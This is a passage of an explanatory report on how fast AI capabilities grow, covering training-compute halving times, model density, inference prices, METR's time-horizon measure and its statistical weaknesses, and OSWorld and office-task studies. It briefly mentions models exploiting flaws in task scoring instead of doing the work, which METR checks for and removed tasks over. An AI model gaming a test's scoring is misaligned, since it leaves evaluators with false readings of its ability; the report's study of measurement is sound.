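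Byrnes's most useful example is nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a small language model. For $73, it can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes attributed roughly 6-fold of this to cheaper hardware, 5-fold to better learning methods, 2.5-fold to software tuning and 8-fold to better data. The halving time varies widely depending on which of these factors are counted as progress.

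| What counts as progress | Saving in seven years | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including hardware | 600-fold | 9 months |
| Data, software tuning and learning methods | 100-fold | 13 months |
| Software tuning and learning methods | 12.5-fold | 23 months |
| Learning methods only | 5-fold | 36 months |

The breakdown is a guess, and the large share credited to data is partly due to the choice of tests. Nanochat trains on educational web pages, which prepare a model for questions about knowledge and reasoning better than GPT-2's training data, which came from pages linked on Reddit.

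The best defence of the eight-month estimate is that it describes the largest models of their day. A company training such a model wants to know how much compute older methods would need to match it, and that amount depends partly on the transformer's growing advantage. Gundlach and colleagues' own estimate for frontier budgets, 11 months, is well within both of Ho and colleagues' intervals. But the 11-month figure relies on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' study had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3.

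Ho and colleagues anticipated some of the criticism. They warned that recent methods might bring little benefit to small models, and that no pair of models in their data showed a saving close to 22,000-fold. They also tried formulas in which the benefit of extra scale changed over time, and these predicted perplexity about as well as the one they chose. We therefore can't tell from their data whether the savings depend on scale, so Gundlach and colleagues' experiments matter despite being small.

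*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that most of the savings have depended on scale but offers a different explanation. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models precisely because compute was growing. With a fixed budget, they might have found methods that suited it instead. The paper also shows how strict the dependence could be, using an extreme case:

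capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With both at 10, capability is 100. If A rises to 1,000 while T stays at 10, capability is still 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better methods.

The evidence supports a halving time of roughly 8 to 11 months for frontier language models up to 2023, compared with the methods of a decade earlier. It doesn't show that someone with a small budget gained as much, or that the halving would have continued at that rate if budgets had stopped growing.

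### Smaller models and lower prices

Developers pay once to train a model, then pay each time someone uses it, and smaller models are generally cheaper to run. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how small a model could be for a given score. They trained a family of reference models and worked out how performance rose with size. A model's capability density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the number it has. If a model with 2 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3.

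The Densing Law study analysed 29 openly available models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density, or capability per parameter, doubled every 3.3 months. MiniCPM, released in February 2024 with 2.4 billion parameters, roughly matched a 7-billion-parameter model from four months earlier. The journal version covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

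Density compares a model with a reference model that is assumed to train on a trillion tokens, however much text the model under test used. A developer can therefore raise a small model's density by training it on far more text, which takes more compute. So density doesn't measure training efficiency, and the halving of size every 3.5 months doesn't mean that training became cheaper at the same rate.

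The trend doesn't seem to apply to knowledge of obscure facts either. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions that a model can't answer by reasoning, such as the year in which a little-known institution opened. Across 100 open models, those with more parameters knew more, but newer models of the same size did no better than older ones. If knowledge had followed the densing law, scores would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. They rose by 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This result is better described as a limit on the law than as a refutation, which is how Li presented it, because the law came from benchmarks that mostly test other skills.

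Prices measure savings more directly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running entire benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, then estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. Counting tokens matters because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a question can cost more even when each token costs less.

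The table gives results for models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything before them.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in price (90% interval) | Open models only, after removing hardware savings |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |
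| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues used open models to remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, since any company can run these models and competition keeps their prices close to cost. After they also removed the effect of hardware prices, which fell about 30% a year, the price of a given performance still fell threefold a year, halving about every seven months. They attributed this remaining fall to better methods.

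That rate depends on the choice of models. Across all open models, the hardware-adjusted price of a given GPQA-Diamond score didn't fall at all, with an interval from a 2.4-fold annual rise to a 1.7-fold annual fall. Developers had other aims for many of these models, such as speed, so the cheapest ones are a better guide to what was possible. But the threefold figure describes only those cheapest models, and the average model didn't improve nearly as fast.

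The level of performance mattered even more. The price of the highest GPQA-Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI found an even wider range in 2025, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from 9-fold a year (halving in almost four months) to 900-fold (halving in about five weeks). Epoch AI's figures are higher partly because they track the price per token, which doesn't count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. They also include the early period after ChatGPT's release, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and rely on fewer models per benchmark.

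The threefold annual fall in running costs is close to the 2.8-fold annual saving in training compute that Ho and colleagues estimated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the agreement as evidence that both estimates are about right. Byrnes regards it as a coincidence, with good reason. Developers can cut running costs roughly 10-fold by spending 10 to 100 times more on training, usually to train a small model on much more text. Running costs can therefore fall while training becomes less efficient.

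Byrnes thinks running costs have fallen mainly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. The small models improve as the large ones do. Xiao and colleagues found that distilled models usually had a lower density than the models they came from. This doesn't contradict Byrnes, because a distilled model can be less dense than the model it came from and still be much cheaper to run than last year's model with the same score.

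### Why a cheaper old ability is not a new one

Nobody can measure a halving time for an ability until some model has it. AlexNet's accuracy was a record in 2012, and the 44-fold reduction in compute covers only the progress after that. Hernandez and Brown thought that the progress needed to first make an ability possible was probably much larger. For example, they guessed that an earlier game-playing design might have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo did. By this argument, the 44-fold figure understates how much the methods improved.

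But a fall in the compute or money needed can also overstate how much more computers can do. Many more people can afford a classifier that matches AlexNet with 44 times less compute, and a company can run it on a phone instead of a server, but it still makes about as many mistakes.

Developers can spend the savings on a more capable model, but the improvement is proportionally much smaller. Under the simple scaling law, doubling effective compute lowers a language model's error by about 3.4%. If costs halved every eight months and the budget stayed the same, error would therefore fall by only about 5% a year.

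Companies have increased their budgets, and the best models have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any given score fell. Among the models that offered the best value on GPQA-Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test constant.

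## How quickly has the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled?

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it can complete half the time. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, developed this measure and publishes the best-known results. It estimates that the time horizon of the best models on software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. For the years since 2023, it estimates shorter doubling times, from about three months to just over four.

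These figures describe language models working as software agents, which write and run code, look things up and correct their own mistakes. They don't measure how well a model writes prose, which may not improve when its time horizon doubles.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds. One of these is to pick out which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer to run). Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software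 scores every task.

METR timed paid professionals as they attempted the tasks. The professionals had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended leading universities. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

A task's human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks without usable attempts, Kwa and colleagues estimated the human time.

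Each model then attempted each of the same tasks about eight times, using a program that let it run commands and see the results. METR recorded each attempt only as a success or a failure. It also checks for attempts that exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results. METR uses the logistic curve, with human time as the measure of difficulty:

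log-odds of success = α − β log₂(human time)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls off more quickly as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so α must equal β log₂(human time). The human time at that point is the model's time horizon:

50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

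Suppose a model has an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6, and human time is measured in minutes. Its horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The formula gives it a 77% chance of completing a 32-minute task and a 23% chance of completing an 8.5-hour task.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. This model's 80% horizon is 26 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, but the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate.

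METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the record-setting models' horizons against the models' release dates. If log₂ of the horizon rises by 0.005 a day, the horizon doubles every 1/0.005 = 200 days. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons. The earlier steps therefore don't make the horizons grow exponentially.

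A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The people METR timed were new to each task, so *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements, compares them to new hires or freelancers. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

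A model's 50% success rate at a given task length comes mostly from tasks it consistently completes and tasks it consistently fails. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Running a model eight times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of eight different tasks, but long tasks are expensive to write.

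### The published results

The earliest model in the study, GPT-2 from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The latest, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long. On Kwa and colleagues' fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR first published the seven-month figure in March 2025, and Semafor reported it that July.

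In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, changed 53 and removed 15, mostly because instructions were confusing, models could exploit the scoring, or the scoring had errors. With the resulting 228 tasks, the doubling time was 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 was still about 196 days. METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because it did not re-run those models on the new tasks.

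Models soon became too capable for even the revised set, which had no task longer than 30 hours. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The exponential trend continued on the new tasks, some of which are far longer than any in the old set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article citing The Information, reports that the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

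| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.4-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | recent frontier models, with longer tasks | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The differences in doubling time look modest, but they compound quickly. The newest figure, about 110 days, falls between the two from January. METR changed the tasks between the last two rows, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a slowdown.

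### Two models or a fitted line

In METR's January table, GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. Between these two models, the horizon grew 91-fold, or 6.5 doublings, in 986 days. It therefore doubled every 151 days on average, which is 20 days longer than METR's figure for the same period.

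The difference comes from the models in between. The table lists seven models that set records on METR's revised tasks. The last column gives the horizon each would have if it lay on the least-squares line through all seven.

| Model | Release | Measured horizon (minutes) | Horizon on the fitted line (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
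| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 67 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 284 |

The line rises from 1.5 to 284 minutes in 986 days, which is 7.5 doublings, or one every 131 days. METR's own regression, which uses 11 record-setting models, gives the same result. When GPT-4 came out, its horizon was more than twice as long as the line gives for that date, so a calculation that starts from GPT-4 makes later growth look slower.

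The estimated doubling time also depends heavily on the starting date. The horizon grew by half a doubling in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then doubled six times in the 18 months between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, or once every 93 days. A trend that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the slower period, which is why METR's figure for the trend since 2024 is as low as 89 days.

Estimates for a single year are even less stable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated 143 days from 2024 models. All these figures are based on METR's original tasks, and only a few models set records in any one year.

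Curves other than an exponential also fit the data. METR found that an exponential described the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, but Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four different curves fit the January data about equally well.

### Individual horizons are imprecise

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates these intervals by drawing many random samples from its tasks and attempts and refitting the curve to each. The interval was wide because Opus 4.6 succeeded on most of METR's tasks. With few failures on the long tasks, the data barely constrain the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate.

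The problem had appeared a year earlier with shorter tasks. The best models of 2025 mostly had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range, as shash42 noted in *How to game the METR plot* (2025). METR had published the topic of each task. A company could therefore raise its model's horizon considerably by training it on similar problems, even unintentionally.

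Alexander Barry examined the statistics behind METR's time horizons in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR research note. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that made every model's curve slightly too shallow. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. If it cut Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon by the full 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time between the two models would rise from 151 to 159 days.

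Barry also found that doing better on short tasks can reduce a model's 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. Such failures would be nearly impossible under a steep logistic curve, so the fitted curve is shallower, which also raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

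A few tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning problems that involve optimising a program or model. Opus 4.6 solved one of these problems every time, while Opus 4.5 had never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation problems. Barry concluded that the drop probably shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%.

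Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Barry considered task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these statistical choices. Task selection can often double or halve a horizon.

The doubling time is much less sensitive to such errors. For example, if Opus 4.6's true horizon were anywhere between 5.3 and 66 hours, a 12-fold range, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 would be between 104 and 163 days. A doubling time from a fitted line would vary even less, because it doesn't depend on a single model.

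Many errors also affect all the models. If the people METR timed had all taken twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. Halving them all would lower the line without changing its slope. Tasks that happen to be unusually easy for AI have a similar effect, since they lengthen every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any single horizon.

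### Different tasks give different doubling times

This argument works only if an error affects old and new models about equally, and METR's January 2026 revision affected them differently. The estimated horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower estimates for the older models and higher ones for the newer models made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

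METR described this as 20% faster progress, but it was the doubling time that became about 20% shorter, which means the growth rate rose by 26%. Neither set of tasks is obviously the right one, and METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks. It considers the new set better overall, but thinks the difficulty of its tasks is probably distributed slightly differently, which would make the measured trend slightly different too.

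METR also switched to different software for running the models, which had a smaller effect overall. But GPT-4o's estimated horizon on the original tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes after the switch. Some of that drop may be due to chance.

The doubling time was shorter on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects with estimates of how long each would take to fix. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it and found that the length of tasks models could complete doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024, roughly half the 143-day doubling time for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

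They suggested that the time estimates for SWE-bench may be too low for the easier problems, because they assume an engineer who already knows the project. A newcomer might need an hour to find a bug that a maintainer could fix in five minutes, while the difference may be proportionally smaller on a large problem. Weaker models' horizons would then be much too short and stronger models' only slightly too short, so growth would look faster than it was. If this explanation is right, METR's own estimates are vulnerable to the same error whenever the human times for short and long tasks are wrong by different proportions.

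### Are the human times right?

METR's January 2026 set has 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the other 26. Across the whole set, 29% of the tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

These estimates are rough. Barry compared them with measured times on tasks that had both, and calculated that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true value, compared with a factor of about three for a single timed attempt. A task estimated to take eight hours could easily take a typical professional three hours or 20.

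Random errors of this kind don't cancel out, because the tasks listed as longest are more likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, just as the highest scorers on an exam are more likely to have been lucky. The strongest models' 50% horizons are therefore probably too long. Barry's rough correction shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by about 25% to 40%, though he stressed that the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. The correction made little difference for models before Claude Opus 4.5.

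The effect on the doubling time is smaller when the trend covers more doublings. If METR's values for long tasks were twice as high as they should be and its values for short tasks were correct, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be 160 minutes instead of 320. The growth since GPT-4 would be 5.5 doublings instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would rise by 18%, from 151 days to 179. Between GPT-2 and o3, which are nearly 12 doublings apart, halving the final horizon would raise the doubling time by only 9%.

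Thomas Kwa argued in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026), that because the human times in the original set span a factor of roughly 10,000, even an error that grows with task length would hardly change the long-run trend. He still stood by a doubling every six to seven months since 2019. But he passed on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no measured times. If METR had consistently misjudged their length, it could also have misjudged how much growth accelerated in 2025.

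Ofir Reich, writing as ErnestScribbler (2026), tested the human times more thoroughly in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in November. METR treats each human time as exact, even when only one or two people finished the task, and ignores failed attempts. Reich carried the uncertainty in human times through every later step, including the estimate of the doubling time.

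The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of Reich's analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If only the fastest of four people finishes a task, for example, that person's time understates how long the task takes most people, and including the other three raises the estimate. Reich also found that if the timed professionals were consistently faster or slower than average, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

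Reich couldn't test for one potentially serious bias, which is that the better engineers may have attempted the harder tasks. If so, their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an average professional, while the times for short tasks would be about right. METR would then have underestimated the strongest models' horizons, and the real doubling time would be shorter than its estimate. This bias would work in the opposite direction to the overestimates that Barry described. Measuring it would require knowing which person attempted which task, and Reich asked METR for that data.

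### Is every doubling the same size?

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, β, however long the task already is. Going from four minutes to eight therefore counts as the same improvement as going from four hours to eight, which might not be true even if the human times were perfectly accurate.

Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption. They used METR's 228 tasks and its results for 26 models, and replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, f:

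log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂(human time))

The curve f converts human time to difficulty and is the same for every model. It can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it never falls, so longer tasks can't become easier on average. In a more detailed version, each task also has its own difficulty, which can be above or below the average for its length.

The conversion curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the models than tasks that took two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

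To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted the curve to about four-fifths of the task families (groups of similar tasks) and used it to predict success on the rest. Both versions of the curve predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures they tried. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincided, so the correction barely changes their horizons.

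They said they didn't dispute that the horizons had grown exponentially. One of their results supports the trend but changes what the trend means. When they rescaled only each model's ability score, α, to match METR's chart, the scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's straight line can't follow the flat stretch, so it seems to average over that stretch and end up measuring general ability on these tasks.

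METR's chart is fairly accurate as a chart of ability, and each doubling of the time horizon represents roughly the same gain. But the minutes and hours aren't entirely literal, so a model with a published horizon of five minutes may not succeed on half of all five-minute tasks. The corrected horizons are better for literal task lengths, but their doublings don't represent equal gains, and a model could go from four minutes to 15 with very little improvement.

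The January tasks ended at 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian saw no reason to assume that the straight parts of the curve continue beyond that. The curve could become flat again or much steeper, so a doubling from one week to two could take far less or far more improvement than a doubling from one hour to two.

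## Do vision and writing tasks show the same doubling time as software tasks?

METR's doubling times of roughly four to seven months come from software tasks and don't apply directly to vision or writing. Models that operate a computer by looking at its screen seem to have improved about as fast as software agents, but their time horizons are far shorter. In text-based office work, the length of task that models can do has doubled every 2.7 months, which seems faster than in software, but their chance of success has risen much more slowly. For much of vision, the time a person needs for a task is such a poor guide to its difficulty that a time horizon has no clear meaning.

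### The horizon depends on the kind of task

METR compared time horizons in several domains and found similar exponential trends outside software, though the horizons themselves differed in length. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model could complete a day-long task of one kind and fail a one-minute task of another.

*Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025), an essay for Epoch AI, gives an extreme example from the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Measured on chess, computers of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days, and today's would have horizons of decades. Yet a computer that played chess well in 1992 couldn't do a day's office work. Ho acknowledges that the calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and time.

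The speed of improvement may differ between domains too. In a reply to Ho, METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that he had started comparing domains and that the rate of increase "also varies significantly". This is compatible with METR's later summary, because two exponential trends can have different doubling times.

### Operating a computer from its screen

OSWorld is a benchmark for models that control an ordinary desktop computer. The model sees a screenshot and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. A typical task takes a person about two minutes. In May 2025 the best system completed 42.5% of the tasks, while people completed about 73%, according to Ho.

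*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 has since scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test. The odds of success rose from 0.7 to 5.1 between the two scores, doubling about every five months. This estimate is rough because it uses only two scores and the test changed between them.

XLANG Lab built OSWorld 2.0 because the original had become too easy for the best models. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the original tasks. One task is to file an expense claim. The model must read the company's guide, find the right amounts on the receipts, check them against bank records and take account of an email that arrives while it is working. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing 20.6% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13%.

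The two versions together give a rough estimate of a time horizon. If Claude Opus 4.8 succeeds 83.5% of the time on two-minute tasks and 20.6% of the time on 1.6-hour tasks, a logistic curve through those points crosses 50% at about 17 minutes. METR's interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on software tasks starts at 5.3 hours, which is almost 20 times as long.

The 17-minute figure may be too high for the newer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded only 20% to 24% of the time on those that take people less than 45 minutes. The new tasks therefore seem harder than the old ones for reasons other than length. XLANG Lab chose them to include difficulties that earlier tests mostly left out, such as conflicting records and information that changes partway through a task.

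The same curve gives a horizon of a little over a minute for the best system of May 2025. Going from there to 17 minutes takes 3.6 doublings, or about one every four months. This rate is close to METR's recent estimates for software and fits its finding of similar trends at different levels. But the calculation assumes that success fell equally steeply with task length in both years, and no one has tested the 2025 system on the longer tasks.

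These results also don't isolate vision. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, models rarely failed because they couldn't work the controls. They forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. On tasks that require visual precision, such as reconstructing a shape in design software, GPT-5.5 earned 51% of the available partial credit, slightly more than its average for the whole test. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 44%, about five points below its average. Poor vision may explain some of the failures, but it can't be the main reason the models finished so few tasks.

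Newer models have higher scores on OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives 72.6% for that model and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing these scores with the 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 could be misleading, because OpenAI's figures may include partial credit, which raises Claude Opus 4.8's score to 54.8%. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gain in speed is separate from any change in the difficulty of the tasks the model can complete.

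### Where human time is a poor measure of difficulty

A time horizon is informative only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. *OSWorld 2.0* found many exceptions, since tasks that people find easy often remain hard for agents. In vision, how long a task takes people can be unrelated to how hard it is for models.

People recognise most objects in well under a second, even in pictures that machines find difficult. Nearly all the photographs in a test such as ImageNet would therefore take a person about the same time. Because task length varies so little, researchers could not fit a curve of success rate against it, even if a model's success rate rose from 10% to 90%.

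Some quick visual tasks are also very hard for models that do well on long software tasks. Reading a clock takes most people a few seconds, but Claude Opus 4.6 misread most of the clocks in ClockBench.

Video has the opposite problem, since human times vary widely but may have little to do with difficulty. A person may spend two hours watching a film to find out what colour coat a character wears in the final scene. If a model can process the whole film, the question is no harder than the same question about a ten-second clip of that scene. Long documents raise the same problem. Ho points out that models can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

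METR doesn't count work as one long task if many people could divide it up. Searching a ten-hour recording for a single event therefore wouldn't count as a ten-hour task, because ten people could each watch an hour. Human time is a better measure when a question requires connecting events across the recording, but the recording's length still doesn't show how many events a viewer has to connect.

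According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR applied its method to video understanding and found only a weak correlation between how long a task takes humans and models' success at it. METR questioned whether the time horizon was a sound measure for video. A high score on a video test, such as Gemini 3 Pro's on Video-MMMU, therefore doesn't translate into a meaningful time horizon or show that the model could understand a video of any particular length.

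A weak link between video length and success can also make the doubling time very short. Suppose one model answers 50% of questions about ten-minute videos correctly, and its successor answers 55%. The more slowly success falls as videos get longer, the more this gain lengthens the time horizon.

| Fall in log-odds when length doubles | Older model's horizon | Newer model's horizon |
|---|---|---|
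| 0.6, typical of METR's software results | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 0.05, almost no effect of length | 10 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |

In the second row, a five-point improvement makes the horizon 16 times longer. Yet the older model would have correctly answered 45% of questions about videos lasting two hours and 40 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian warn against treating such a jump as a large gain in capability, because the models' chances of success are similar at both lengths.

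They suggest that human time may not be the best scale for some other fields, such as robotics. For video, researchers could instead count the separate moments a viewer must combine to answer a question. Any such scale would need the same check of whether it predicts which questions models get wrong.

### Text-based work

The best evidence on task length outside software comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026). The researchers took the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks that make up each occupation and kept those where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do the task.

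The sample has 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, from fields including law, management and equipment repair. Mertens and colleagues collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. American workers with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation each judged five answers to an example. The researchers didn't tell the workers that the answers came from AI.

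The workers also estimated how long each task would take a person, and the median was 2.75 hours. They rated each answer from 1 to 9. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's output, and a 9 means it is better than that. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

Success depended much less on task length than it did in METR's software tests. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of logistic curve and found that making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of an acceptable answer by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. When they fitted METR's data, the same increase in length lowered the log-odds by 1.08, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 34%.

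They considered several explanations for the difference. METR's set includes very short tasks that nearly every model can do, but leaving those out only reduced the 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve, but the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. METR's estimates are typically off by only about a factor of two, judging by Barry's comparison. The workers may have been less accurate, since they were guessing the length of a task from a short description, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

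Mertens and colleagues think the type of task matters more than its subject. METR's tasks usually have a definite solution that a program can check, while many office tasks have several acceptable answers. In Mertens and colleagues' data, computer and mathematical occupations also had a fairly flat curve, with a fall of 0.29, so subject matter alone doesn't explain why METR's curve is so steep.

The design of the study may also have made long tasks easier. Every example had to contain all the information needed, so models didn't have to search through files, operate software or talk to other people over several days. The results on OSWorld 2.0 suggest that these demands are part of what makes long work difficult. A worker may say that a report takes two days when most of that time goes to gathering facts, which the model in this study received at the start.

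In about half of the occupational groups, including legal work, task length had no statistically detectable effect on success. In arts, design and media, which includes much professional writing, a tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.18. These results cover work ranging from planning to explaining a decision, so they don't measure prose quality separately.

#### Rapid doubling with modest gains

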